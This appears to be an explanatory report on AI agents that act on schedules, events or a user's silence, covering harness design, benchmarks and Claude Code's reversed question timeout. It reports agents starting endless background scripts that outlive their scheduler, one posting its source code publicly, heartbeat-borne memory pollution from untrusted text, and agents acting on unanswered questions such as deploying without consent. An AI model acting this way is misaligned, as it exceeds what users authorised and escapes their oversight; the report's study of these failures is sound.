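# AI agents that act on the passage of time or on a user's silence, and the oversight they need

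## How an agent can act without being asked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as write text, such as sending an email, editing a file or booking a table. Most AI systems do nothing until a person sends a message, but a growing number also start work at a set hour, when an email arrives, or because someone has not answered a question. In January 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an early form of this called Tasks, which let subscribers schedule reminders and summaries, such as an overview of the day's financial news at market close (Fortune, 2025). By late 2026 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered features that went much further.

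An agent that starts on its own still follows a rule. The user or the company behind the product may have written the rule, or the agent may have scheduled its own next task. The rule can have the agent act simply because time has passed or a person hasn't replied, and that person may well be asleep when the agent acts.

### What wakes up, and what it wakes up with

A language model cannot start work on its own. It generates text only when a program calls it. That program, called the harness, starts the model's turns, supplies its context, runs its tools and enforces permissions. A turn begins with an input and ends when the agent stops and hands back control, and it may include dozens of tool calls. The context is the text the model can read during a turn, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results.

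A session is the record that turns add to. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) defines it as the transcript of messages and tool calls. A long session outgrows what the model can read at once, so the context may hold only part of it. *The Agentic Runtime*, by aicentral, describes a hosted service in which the session is an append-only log, and the harness goes back to it for material that it has trimmed from the context.

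So "the agent woke at seven" means that the harness started a turn at seven. According to Anthropic's guide, even an always-on agent sleeps most of the time. It wakes when something arrives, deals with it, saves a note of what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each such stretch of work a run. It advises developers against letting every source of work call the agent directly, since two arrivals at once can start competing runs and a crash can lose one altogether. Instead, it recommends that each source write to a durable list, from which a background worker takes one item at a time. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation for people who build on that company's servers, warns that saved schedules survive a restart but timers held in working memory do not.

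In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that stored state sets these systems apart, whether or not they run continuously. If an agent resets after each task, a designer can more or less judge its safety by checking whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. That check is no longer enough once a record from last month can authorise an action today. The survey counts "trigger state", the stored conditions for acting unprompted, among such records. This seems right, and it means that a trigger is partly a timing device and partly a permission somebody gave earlier.

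Agents also ask people two kinds of question. A clarifying question asks for a fact or a preference, such as which of two dentists the user means. A permission prompt asks whether the agent may take a particular action, such as sending a message. OpenAI separates the two in its July 2026 release notes for ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, which say users can "answer questions" and "approve important actions". The two look alike on a phone screen, but the difference matters when nobody replies. The agent can sometimes make a decent guess at missing information, but even a correct guess that the user would approve an action doesn't give it the authority to act.

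### Clock, event and silence triggers

A clock trigger starts an agent's turn at a set time or interval. An event trigger starts a turn when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. A silence trigger starts or continues an agent's work because a person has done nothing for a set period.

Product terms do not match these distinctions. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* uses "schedule" for both a daily 7 a.m. briefing and a rule that fires when the user's manager sends an email, while Anthropic's guide counts a scheduled task as one type of "event". Four examples illustrate the distinctions.

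A reminder the user set is a clock trigger. In Android Authority's hands-on test, *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, the reviewer asked for a twice-weekly grocery reminder, with a weather warning if the forecast was bad. The forecast changed the reminder's wording, but the reminder came at the scheduled time regardless of how much the reviewer had used ChatGPT in between.

An agent that sends a check-in after three days without a message is acting on a silence trigger. If the user writes on the second day, the agent has no reason to send it.

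An agent that replies to incoming email is responding to an event trigger, so any outsider whose message matches the filter can start a turn. Some features that appear to respond to events actually run on a schedule. CMOtech reports that ChatGPT's monitoring tasks check periodically and cannot run more than once an hour. Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?* describes Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant that looks through the user's connected accounts every few hours. An urgent email could wait hours for the next check.

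A countdown is a silence trigger, even though it ends at a set time as a clock trigger does. For example, an agent might draft a reply to a customer and announce that it will send the draft at five o'clock unless the user objects. The user hasn't asked for the email to be sent, so the end of the countdown takes the place of their answer. A user can also stop an ordinary reminder by deleting it before it fires, but a reminder needs no further answer because the user has already asked for it. When the agent has announced an action that the person can still stop, the countdown is a veto window. When it has asked a question, whatever the system does at the end of the countdown is its timeout default.

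### Why a silence trigger is a clock that the person resets

A user's silence produces no event that an agent can respond to, so the harness has to run a timer and watch for new activity. A clock trigger fires at a set time $T$, while a silence trigger fires at $t_{\text{last}} + D$, where $t_{\text{last}}$ is the time of the user's last activity and $D$ is a set length of time. Each new activity moves $t_{\text{last}}$ forward and delays the silence trigger.

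The three-day check-in is sent once a user has been silent for three days. If she last wrote at noon on Monday, it arrives at noon on Thursday. If she writes again at six on Wednesday evening, it moves to six on Saturday evening. If she writes every other day, it never arrives, though neither the rule nor the instructions have changed. A countdown works the same way, except that it starts when the agent announces something or asks a question, and a reply usually cancels it instead of restarting it.

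Her behaviour is therefore an input to the program, just as a message would be, but she may not know that she is supplying it. A weekend without phone signal, for example, can start an agent's turn without her deciding anything. The designer also has to choose what counts as activity, which might be a message in that one conversation, any use of the app, or opening the notification. The harness can only count what it can detect, so a user who read the question and went to deal with it in person may look exactly like one who never saw it.

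Silence triggers are harder to test in advance than time-based schedules. Google offers a "Run now" command that lets a user try out a new time-based schedule and get a reasonable preview of what the task will do. A developer couldn't use such a command to find out how often a silence trigger will fire over a year of holidays, illnesses and broken phones.

### What silence can bring about

Silence can have three effects, and a product may combine them.

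The agent may stop when the user is silent. CMOtech reports that ChatGPT's unattended tasks may pause automatically after a period of inactivity, so a user's silence can turn off a scheduled trigger. Claude Duet stops at a narrower point, before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It shows the user the proposed action and proceeds only if the user approves.

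The agent may act when time passes or the user stays silent. The check-in message is a mild case because the agent only sends the same person another message. The email countdown is a stronger case, as is any timer after which an agent answers its own question, such as the question timer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

An agent can also escalate, which means passing a matter to another person or body because the first person has not responded. For example, an assistant for an elderly man who lives alone might message his daughter if he has not replied by noon. Escalation should be treated separately from the second effect because it involves someone who may never have agreed to take part, and because it can disclose something about the man.

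Engineers call a system fail-open if it proceeds when it gets no answer, as the email countdown does, and fail-closed if it stops or refuses, as Duet's approval step does.

The terms describe single decisions better than whole products, because most products mix them. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes custom rules that let users sort actions into those a Dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Only the actions that need approval raise the question of what happens if the user doesn't answer. Duet likewise will not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user says yes. An agent that fails closed on one action can still continue its other work. According to Inc. Russia, Duet reads and drafts independently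 and asks only before it acts in the user's name.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that a Dot without an assigned task does "proactive research" through the user's connected apps. This is close to a silence trigger, because the Dot starts working when it has no instructions. OpenAI limits the effect by making this mode read-only, so the Dot can look through the apps but cannot send messages, change anything in them or operate the browser.

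### How common such agents are in late 2026

Clock triggers have become a standard consumer feature. Meta (2026) announced in July that people could set up a task in Meta AI once and then leave it alone, such as a running plan every Monday morning or a daily briefing that points out double bookings. The features launched first in selected markets, with WhatsApp to follow. Google's Gemini Spark runs tasks hourly, daily, weekly, monthly or yearly, or when an email arrives or there is news on a chosen topic. A user can have up to 50 active schedules. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark*, Spark became available in more countries and on a cheaper US subscription in mid-July, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, Nigeria or the United Kingdom.

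OpenAI lets ChatGPT users set up tasks that start from a new Gmail message, a post in a Slack channel or activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to shared code), though not on its Free and Go plans. Its Dots go further and can start investigating a software bug when a colleague mentions it in Slack. Anthropic introduced Duet on 21 October to a waiting list of US subscribers. Three weeks later it published its guide for other companies that want to build always-on agents, which reports a "resurgence" of them. Anthropic attributes this to newer models, which it says are better at judging when to check in with the user and cost less on long tasks. It says Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark. Because Anthropic sells these models, its claim about judgement would benefit from outside evidence, while its claim about cost is easier to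 check.

User numbers for OpenAI's and Meta's agents are large, but they don't separate people who leave an agent working unattended from people who only chat with one. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* gives OpenAI's count as more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding agent. The June figure of about 5 million covered Codex alone, so comparing the two overstates the growth. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated 2.8 million downloads in two weeks for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September.

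Makers advertise agents that act at set times or in response to events. They say much less in these announcements about a user's silence, and where they do mention it, silence usually stops the agent from doing something.

### The case for letting agents start on their own

The simplest argument for agents that act without being asked is that work can continue while people sleep. Early versions could not always do this. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks* noted that Anthropic's desktop agent skipped its scheduled tasks if the computer was asleep and ran them once it woke. Gemini Spark, Dots and Duet all run on the companies' own servers, so they keep working when the user's laptop is closed.

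People also run short of attention. Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* lists subscription renewals, school deadlines, appointments and forms to return, none of them difficult, and observes that there are too many of them. An agent that has to wait for a request is little help with a deadline, because someone who has forgotten the deadline will also forget to ask. Android Authority's reviewer had ChatGPT watch a software repository for security updates. It sent nothing for four days, then alerted him on the fifth, when the developers released a major patch, so he did not have to check every day.

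The same Tom's Guide writer still wants a human to approve purchases, messages and consequential account changes. That is a sensible default, but waiting for approval can also do harm. Suppose an agent notices on Friday night that a small firm's web address expires on Sunday, and the owner is out of reach until Monday. The firm may lose the address if the agent waits, but an agent that renews it without approval may be paying for something the owner had decided to drop. Which error is worse depends on the sums involved and whether anyone can undo it, so an agent that always waits will sometimes make the worse one.

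Google cautions that Gemini Spark's monitors are not ideal for time-critical tasks. A scheduled task also does not run if the user has reached a usage limit or already has 15 tasks running. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* advises people not to schedule anything they consider sensitive, because Gemini "is still learning and can make mistakes".

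## Acting on a clock: schedules, heartbeats and self-set wake-ups

A daily 7 a.m. briefing gives an agent one job at a set time. A heartbeat also wakes the agent on a recurring timer, but with the broader task of checking whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and message through apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram, turns heartbeats on by default.

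### One OpenClaw heartbeat, step by step

According to OpenClaw's guide, *Heartbeat*, the default heartbeat interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect to an Anthropic model through certain kinds of login. An agent's owner might keep the 30-minute default and write a checklist with two entries, one about urgent email and one about meetings that need preparation.

When the half hour is up, the harness first checks whether to start a turn. If the main conversation is busy, or a scheduled job is running or waiting, it delays the heartbeat and tries again later. If the owner has set active hours, the harness skips any heartbeat outside them and resumes with the next one inside. No active hours are set by default, so heartbeats run through the night. An owner who enters the same start and end time, perhaps meaning "all day", turns heartbeats off, because the harness treats this as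 a window of zero length.

The harness then looks for the checklist, a text file named HEARTBEAT.md. If the file holds only headings and blank lines, the harness skips the run and saves the cost of calling the model. If there is no file, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Deleting the checklist therefore gives the agent more freedom than emptying it. Entries can have their own intervals, such as 30 minutes for email and two hours for the calendar, and the harness includes only the entries that are due.

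Next, the harness adds a fixed prompt to the conversation. The agent is instructed to read the checklist and follow it strictly, with the warning "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." If nothing needs attention, the agent should reply HEARTBEAT_OK. The model receives the prompt as a user message, as if the owner had typed it.

The agent now has an ordinary turn with its usual tools. It might search the inbox, find a message from the landlord about a burst pipe, and write an alert, which the harness sends on if the owner has chosen a destination. Perhaps more often, it finds nothing and replies with the code, and the harness drops the reply so the owner never sees it. The chat history screen also hides the prompt, although the underlying transcript can keep both the prompt and the reply.

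The harness discards a reply if HEARTBEAT_OK comes at the start or end and no more than 300 characters of other text remain. If a model wrote a short warning about the pipe and then added the code by mistake, the user would not see the warning. OpenClaw instructs models to leave the code out of alerts. It also offers a structured reply with a separate yes-or-no field for notifying the user, which seems safer than relying on where the code appears in a message.

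### What the agent can read when it wakes

By default, OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the main conversation, so the agent can read what the owner has recently told it. If she has already called a plumber and mentioned it in the chat, the agent may notice.

The drawback is that heartbeats use many tokens (the fragments of text that models process), because the harness sends the conversation to the model again each time. OpenClaw estimates that running each heartbeat in a fresh session cuts its use from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, that reduces the daily total from about 4.8 million tokens to at most 240,000.

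A shared conversation also lets text the agent reads in the background carry over into the owner's chats. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw's version of 24 January 2026, using a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Untrusted text an agent read during a heartbeat could enter the shared session, and the agent could later save it to long-term memory. This required no action from the owner, who might not have seen any of it. In February a developer proposed removing "nothing to do" turns from the transcript. The paper argues that the wider risk would remain because the heartbeat and the owner's chat would still share one context.

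Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has both heartbeats and scheduled jobs. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a heartbeat as a recurring instruction that belongs to one conversation and can draw on everything in it. Scheduled jobs, which developers call cron jobs, each start in a fresh session. Nous Research recommends a heartbeat when the recurring prompt needs the conversation's context and a scheduled job when the task is self-contained.

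A fresh session can't pick up an abandoned plan from an old chat, but its prompt has to include everything the agent needs. "Chase the supplier we talked about" wouldn't tell the agent which supplier to contact. If the user resets a conversation in a messaging app, Hermes clears that conversation's heartbeat, but a scheduled job continues until someone pauses or removes it.

Claude Code's repeated prompts are closer to heartbeats. When a user types the command /loop, the harness repeatedly sends the same prompt in the open session. If the user gives no prompt, the harness uses a built-in one that has Claude continue unfinished work from the conversation, look after the current pull request and then tidy up. Under this built-in prompt, Anthropic permits irreversible actions, such as deletions, only where they continue work already authorised in the transcript.

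### What happens to missed runs

An agent's next run may come due while the laptop is asleep, the server is restarting, or the agent is still busy. Designs handle these cases differently.

| Design | Where the prompt arrives | What happens to missed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw heartbeat | The main conversation, unless the owner chooses a fresh session | Tries again later if the agent was busy; skips runs outside active hours |
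| Hermes heartbeat | The conversation where the user set it | Merges several missed runs into one |
| Hermes scheduled job | A fresh session | Runs late within a catch-up window, otherwise skips |
| Claude Code /loop | The open session | Runs once if Claude was busy; does not catch up if the session was closed |

Merging missed heartbeats loses little, because five inbox checks in a row would find much the same messages. Scheduled jobs are harder, since only some are still worth doing late. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* sets the catch-up window at half the interval between runs, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. If a daily 9 a.m. job misses its slot, Hermes runs it if the machine comes back at 10.30, but leaves it until the next day if the machine comes back at noon. That suits a news summary, but a job that places an order when a market opens might do harm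 even 20 minutes late, so users can set the window to zero.

An interrupted run is riskier than a missed one. If the machine crashes halfway through, the agent may or may not have sent an email it was meant to send. Hermes records the outcome of such a run as unknown and never repeats it automatically. If a network failure stops a recurring job before any call to the model, Hermes does retry it, after 5, 15 and 30 minutes, because the agent can't have done anything yet that a retry would duplicate.

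Claude Code handles one-off reminders less reliably than recurring tasks. When a user reopens a session, the harness restores recurring tasks but not reminders whose time has passed. Someone who asks for a reminder to call the bank at three, closes the session at lunch and reopens it at four gets no reminder. Recurring tasks can also start late. Anthropic delays most of them by up to half the gap between runs, with a limit of 30 minutes, so that many sessions don't call its servers at the same moment. A daily 9 a.m. task may therefore start at 9.30.

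### When a timer's prompt looks like a message from the user

Chat models receive input in labelled parts. The system message contains the developer's instructions, tool messages contain the output of tools, and user messages contain whatever the person types. Developers train models to treat user messages as requests from the person they are working for.

OpenClaw and Nous Research both deliver the timer's prompt as a user message. This is simple to build and keeps costs down, because the system message stays unchanged and the model's provider can reuse earlier computation. But an OpenClaw agent on default settings may receive up to 48 user messages a day that no user wrote.

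A model that mistakes a scheduled message for one from its user could wrongly conclude that the user is present. Suppose an agent finds two flights at ten in the evening and asks its owner which to book. She went to bed at nine, but at half past ten a scheduled wake-up arrives as a user message. If the model thinks she sent it, it may conclude that she has seen the question and chosen to ignore it.

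The model could also misjudge what its owner wants. OpenClaw's default prompt guards against this with its warning about old tasks. But a custom prompt replaces the default, so an owner who writes her own loses the warning unless she copies it across. If her prompt is "fix anything broken on the website", the model receives it as a new request every half hour, even though she wrote it once, perhaps months ago. The chat screen hides the timer's prompts, so the model sees these repeated requests in the conversation but she doesn't.

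How often models make these mistakes is unclear. OpenClaw's standard wording is easy to recognise, and by default its system message explains heartbeats. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest observed case, though it involves a different mix-up. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents built on OpenClaw. One agent, Flux, received its own earlier chat messages labelled with its user ID and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. Flux ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and other models may cope better. Still, the case shows that a wrong label can change what an agent does, even when the text is harmless.

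The harness tracks which messages came from a timer. OpenClaw flags heartbeat runs internally and counts only real messages when it works out how long a conversation has been idle. Without that rule, every heartbeat would restart the idle clock, and an agent meant to check in after three days of silence would never do so. Similarly, when someone replies to a scheduled report, Hermes by default marks the quoted report as a past delivery, so that the model doesn't treat its action items as new requests.

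A developer could give the model the same information by labelling each timer prompt with its source and the time of the user's last real message. Nous Research's example of a heartbeat displays such a label, "recurring instruction, fires every 15m". A plain-text label helps prevent honest mix-ups more than attacks, since an attacker could type the same words into an email that the agent reads. For actions that matter, it would be safer for the harness to check its own record of what started the turn.

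### Agents that set their own next wake-up

In the examples so far, a person chose the interval. In Claude Code, a user can leave the interval out, and Claude then picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. It picks a short delay while a software build is finishing and a longer one when nothing is happening, and the harness prints the delay and the reason. Claude can also end the loop when the work is done. If Claude finishes a round without setting a delay or ending the loop, the harness schedules one more wake-up about 20 minutes later, and it ends the loop if Claude again does neither.

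An agent may control what it does on waking as well as when it wakes. OpenClaw's checklist is an ordinary file that the agent can rewrite when the owner asks. The owner can also add a line to the heartbeat prompt telling the agent to update the checklist whenever it becomes stale. The agent then writes instructions for its own future turns, and the owner may not look at the file again for weeks.

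Hermes places tighter limits on agents that create new wake-ups. In an ordinary chat, the agent can add and edit scheduled jobs at the user's request, but an agent started by the scheduler cannot do so unless the user changes a setting. Nous Research says this guards against runaway loops, in which each job creates more jobs. Users who lift the restriction can still see all jobs, including those the agent made, in a single list and edit or remove any of them.

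*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Its agents work on open-ended problems in mathematics and programming, and heartbeats prompt them to take notes, organise what they have learned, or change direction after several rounds without progress. Developers can define these heartbeats in advance, or the agents can create their own. Letting agents do this seems reasonable when a program scores every solution and the agents work in isolated folders, because a badly timed heartbeat there wastes some computing time. An agent with access to someone's email could waste other people's time too.

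### PM-Bench: remembering to act at the right moment

Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory". *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests how well language models do this by adapting Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to test prospective memory.

The agent works through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities to continue the day. It must also decide whether any task from earlier is now due, choosing from a menu that mixes real tasks with decoys. Of the 81 scored tasks, some depend on the time and others on an event, and the scenario cancels or reschedules a few. Eleven sources of information, including the clock and email, stay hidden until the agent checks them.

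Liu and Gabriel score the results with a measure known as F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of due tasks the agent carried out at the right step, $FP$ is the number of actions it took when they were not due, and $FN$ is the number of due tasks it missed. An agent scores badly if it does nothing or if it does everything at every step.

They ran eight models in eight set-ups. In one, the model worked without help, and in another it kept a to-do list. In three more it received heartbeats, which here were reminders to consider checking the hidden sources. The model could switch the heartbeat on and off itself in one of these three, and in the other two the harness sent one every 30 or 60 simulated minutes.

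| Set-up | Average F1 | False positives, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 199 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 |
| Heartbeat the agent controls | 65.1% | 178 |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |

The fixed heartbeats made the average score worse than it was with no help. With a reminder every 30 minutes, the agent caught 15.8% of the tasks that depended on a hidden source other than the clock, compared with 10.0% when it controlled the heartbeat itself. But false positives more than doubled, since each reminder is another opportunity to act wrongly. Checking more often did not solve the problem either. A set-up with a coordinator and three helper agents made 1,661 checks, compared with 130 for the self-controlled heartbeat, and averaged only 45.2%.

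The evidence that agents should control their own heartbeats is thin. Most of the advantage comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% without help to 71.9%. Without that model, the average for the self-controlled heartbeat falls to about 64.1%, slightly below the to-do list at 65.0%. Three of the eight models did worse with the self-controlled heartbeat than with no help. All the runs also used the same simulated week, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

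The paper's abstract attributes the 65.1% to an agent using GPT-5.4, but in the detailed results it is the average across all eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that set-up. PM-Bench also differs from a real heartbeat in that the simulation calls the model at every step, with or without a reminder, so the reminders affect what the agent pays attention to but never have to wake it.

### ReLiveGym: sleeping, watching and scheduling

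Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, tested the waking itself. They replayed weeks of real news, market data, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards, and gave agents eight tasks to carry out over that time. A simulated clock moved forward only when the agent waited. They compared three ways of waiting:

- With a sleep tool, the agent names a length of time and the harness wakes it when that time is up.
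- With a watcher, the agent writes a small program that keeps checking for a condition and hands control back when the agent should look.
- With a schedule, the harness wakes the agent at regular times that the researchers set. The agent cannot change those, but it can add wake-ups of its own.

Agents did badly with the sleep tool on some routine tasks, such as keeping a fund's records of company filings up to date. On that task, GPT-5.6 terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, got 23.3% of the filings right and on time with the sleep tool, 70.9% with a watcher and 83.1% with a schedule. Agents using the sleep tool on tasks like this sometimes skipped whole days.

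Agents made their worst forecasts when they woke on a schedule. They estimated probabilities for elections, conflicts and economic events, and a score of zero meant doing no better than always giving the average rate of such events. GPT-5.6 terra scored 34.2 with a watcher, 16.6 with the sleep tool and −5.4 with a schedule. Agents on a schedule woke most often and kept pushing their estimates towards certainty, so they were confidently wrong more often. Jin and colleagues' result is consistent with PM-Bench, where extra prompting also led agents to do too much.

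Watchers can be very cheap because the program checks without calling the model. In one task, GPT-5.6 luna, another of OpenAI's cheaper models, had to report three market prices every hour for two weeks. Each run cost about one cent with a watcher and about $7 on a schedule. But average accuracy was 73.9% with the watcher and 99.4% with the schedule, and the watcher results varied greatly from run to run. A mistake in a watcher can repeat every hour until something wakes the model to correct it.

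The most striking failure came from Claude Haiku 4.5 on a task that required one digest of Reddit posts a day. In one run with the sleep tool, it delivered the digests for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to hand in the rest on the last day. It averaged 42.4% on this task with the sleep tool and 95.6% on a schedule. A daily wake-up that the agent can't cancel is a simple protection against oversleeping, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do anything once awake. In one run of a different task, Qwen3.7-plus woke on schedule every time and did nothing.

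Agents also tended to stick with their initial interval. On a task to spot Reddit posts that would become popular, a Qwen run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. Jin and colleagues partly remedied this by starting three copies of the agent, accepting only the work of whichever had done best so far, and dropping the weaker ones early. This raised the Reddit score for both models they tried, at about 1.6 times the cost on average, but did not reliably improve predictions of sudden market moves.

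These results don't identify a single best method. On every task, differences between repeated runs of the same model and waiting method explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or method did. The researchers ran each combination only three to six times and left out the most powerful models because of the expense. The case for a fixed minimum schedule on routine work looks fairly strong, but it is much less certain which method suits work that relies heavily on judgement.

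### Background jobs with no end condition

An agent can also fail by never stopping. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues tried to draw two agents, Ash and Flux, into endless loops. In the first attempt, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to keep checking for recently changed files until there were none. The attempt failed because Ash stopped after checking for about three minutes at growing intervals.

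The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into its HEARTBEAT.md file and to monitor the file in case it went stale. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had an end condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

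In another test, the researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days, during which the agents designed a protocol for coordinating. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat with a long conversation attached. The low cost may be part of the problem, since nobody gets a surprising bill that makes them look. The scripts were even harder to notice. They ran directly on the server, outside OpenClaw's scheduler, so they would have kept running even if the owner had turned off heartbeats and deleted every scheduled job. An expiry date on schedules, such as Claude Code's seven-day limit on recurring tasks, would not have stopped them either.

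Someone asked for each of these endless jobs. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to work independently, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run in the OpenClaw version they started with, which may partly explain this, although the pattern continued after they upgraded. The endless jobs came from ordinary requests to "keep an eye on" something. A person who hears that will usually stop once it no longer seems worth the effort, but someone has to specify when a script should stop.

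## Acting on an unanswered question

An agent that asks its user a question needs a rule for how long to wait for an answer. With no time limit, a question asked at eleven at night can hold up the work until morning, but an agent that waits only a minute may decide before the user has finished reading.

A system's timeout default is what it does when the time to answer runs out. It might carry on, refuse, stop or ask someone else. This differs from a veto window, in which the agent has already chosen an action and told the person, who can still stop it. After an unanswered question, the agent still has to choose, and the person may not find out what it chose until much later.

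Programmers faced this problem well before language models. MathWorks (2016), which makes the technical programming software MATLAB, described a user whose program asked people about some database settings before changing them. The program sometimes ran on a schedule with nobody there, so he wanted it to pick the default answer and continue if nobody responded after a while. MATLAB's standard question box paused the program until someone closed it, and working around that required a separate timer. The programmer could still choose the default in advance and check that it was harmless, whereas a language model chooses its answer while it is running.

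### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished waiting for approval from waiting for an objection in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. Their ten levels of automation range from a person doing the whole job to the computer deciding what to do and whether to tell anyone.

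At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and then reports what it did. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a version of the scale in which level six gives the human a restricted time to veto. Twenty seconds' notice would satisfy that wording but not the earlier one.

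Suppose an agent wants to merge a change into a company's code. At both level five and level six, it merges the change if the user says yes and doesn't if she says no. The levels differ only when she doesn't answer, so moving an agent from five to six affects exactly the people who don't respond, including any who never saw the message. The scale doesn't settle how likely those people are to agree or whether their silence could count as consent.

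A question with a timer spans more than one level. While the agent waits, it offers options and perhaps recommends one, which is about level three. When the time runs out, it picks an option, carries on and reports later, which is closer to level seven. This shift can happen within a minute, while the user still believes she is making the decision.

### One minute in Claude Code 2.1.198

Claude Code can pause during a task to ask the user a multiple-choice question through a tool called AskUserQuestion. It used to wait until the user answered, but version 2.1.198, which Anthropic released on 1 July 2026, waited only 60 seconds.

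None of the 30 entries in Anthropic's list of changes for that version mentioned the timer, but the program contained traces of it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an entry on a site that catalogues software releases, lists new settings for "AFK" ("away from keyboard") countdowns and timeouts.

The most detailed account is a 6,000-word analysis that the developer Olaf Alders published on 17 July after comparing the code of successive versions. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises his findings. Alders wrote the prose himself but had Claude do the research, and he labelled Claude's output. The finer details therefore depend partly on Claude's reading of compressed code, but the Anthropic employee who made the change later confirmed the main facts.

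Suppose Claude had built a payment page and asked whether to deploy it to staging, a private copy of the website for testing, or to production, the live site that customers use. The screen showed no time limit for the first 40 seconds, then a countdown for the last 20. At 60 seconds, the harness closed the question and sent the model a message saying that nobody had responded and the user might be away. The message also read, "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

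This message at least didn't mislead the model by presenting a guess as the user's answer. But it gave the same instruction whether Claude had asked about the colour of a button or the choice between staging and production.

Claude can ask several questions at once, and the problem was worse when a user had answered only some of them. If a user was interrupted after answering two of four, the harness submitted those two and left the model to guess the rest. People often revise an early answer after reading a later question. Someone who chose the cheaper database and then learned from the third question that it couldn't handle the expected traffic would have wanted to change that answer.

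### Why the exemption for permission prompts did not protect everyone

The timer did not apply to permission prompts or to the screen where a user approves Claude's plan. This follows the distinction between asking for authority and asking for information, which Anthropic also draws in its developer documentation.

The exemption only helps users who still get permission prompts. Some people run Claude Code with an option named "dangerously skip permissions", which turns the prompts off. Others approve particular commands in advance, including the one that deploys a website. They may have good reasons, since an agent that asks before every command can't do much overnight.

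If a user has already approved the deploy command, Claude's question about staging or production is her last chance to keep the page off the live site. If she doesn't answer and Claude guesses production, the harness runs the command because it is on her approved list. She approved deployments in general, but she may have done so expecting Claude to ask where to deploy.

nocode.tech's headline therefore overstates the case, because the timer never approved a permission prompt. The article also ends by recommending no-code platforms, which are the site's subject. But its main criticism holds up. A question that asks for information can work as a permission prompt when the user has turned the real ones off.

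Many more people may soon be in a similar position. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer approves actions one by one. In October Anthropic said it would extend this default to new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode is much safer than skipping permissions altogether, and Anthropic reports that in its own tests it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. But as permission prompts become rarer, clarifying questions make up a larger share of the chances a person has to give input before the agent acts.

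### The reversal and the setting that remains

On 2 July Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks problems with Claude Code. Within an hour another user had found that the timer could be changed through an undocumented environment variable, a setting that users enter outside the program. By nocode.tech's count, the issue drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. While the issue was open, Anthropic released version 2.1.199 and again did not mention the timer in its list of 24 changes.

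About two days after Nogin's report, Anthropic reversed the default in version 2.1.200. According to the release note, questions "no longer auto-continue by default", and users can opt in to a timeout in the settings menu.

The reversal could only help people who installed it. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a blog post dated 9 July 2026, describes Claude answering its own questions three times in one day while the writer was at the keyboard thinking. The post's fix requires version 2.1.200 or later, so the writer was probably still using one of the two earlier versions when this happened.

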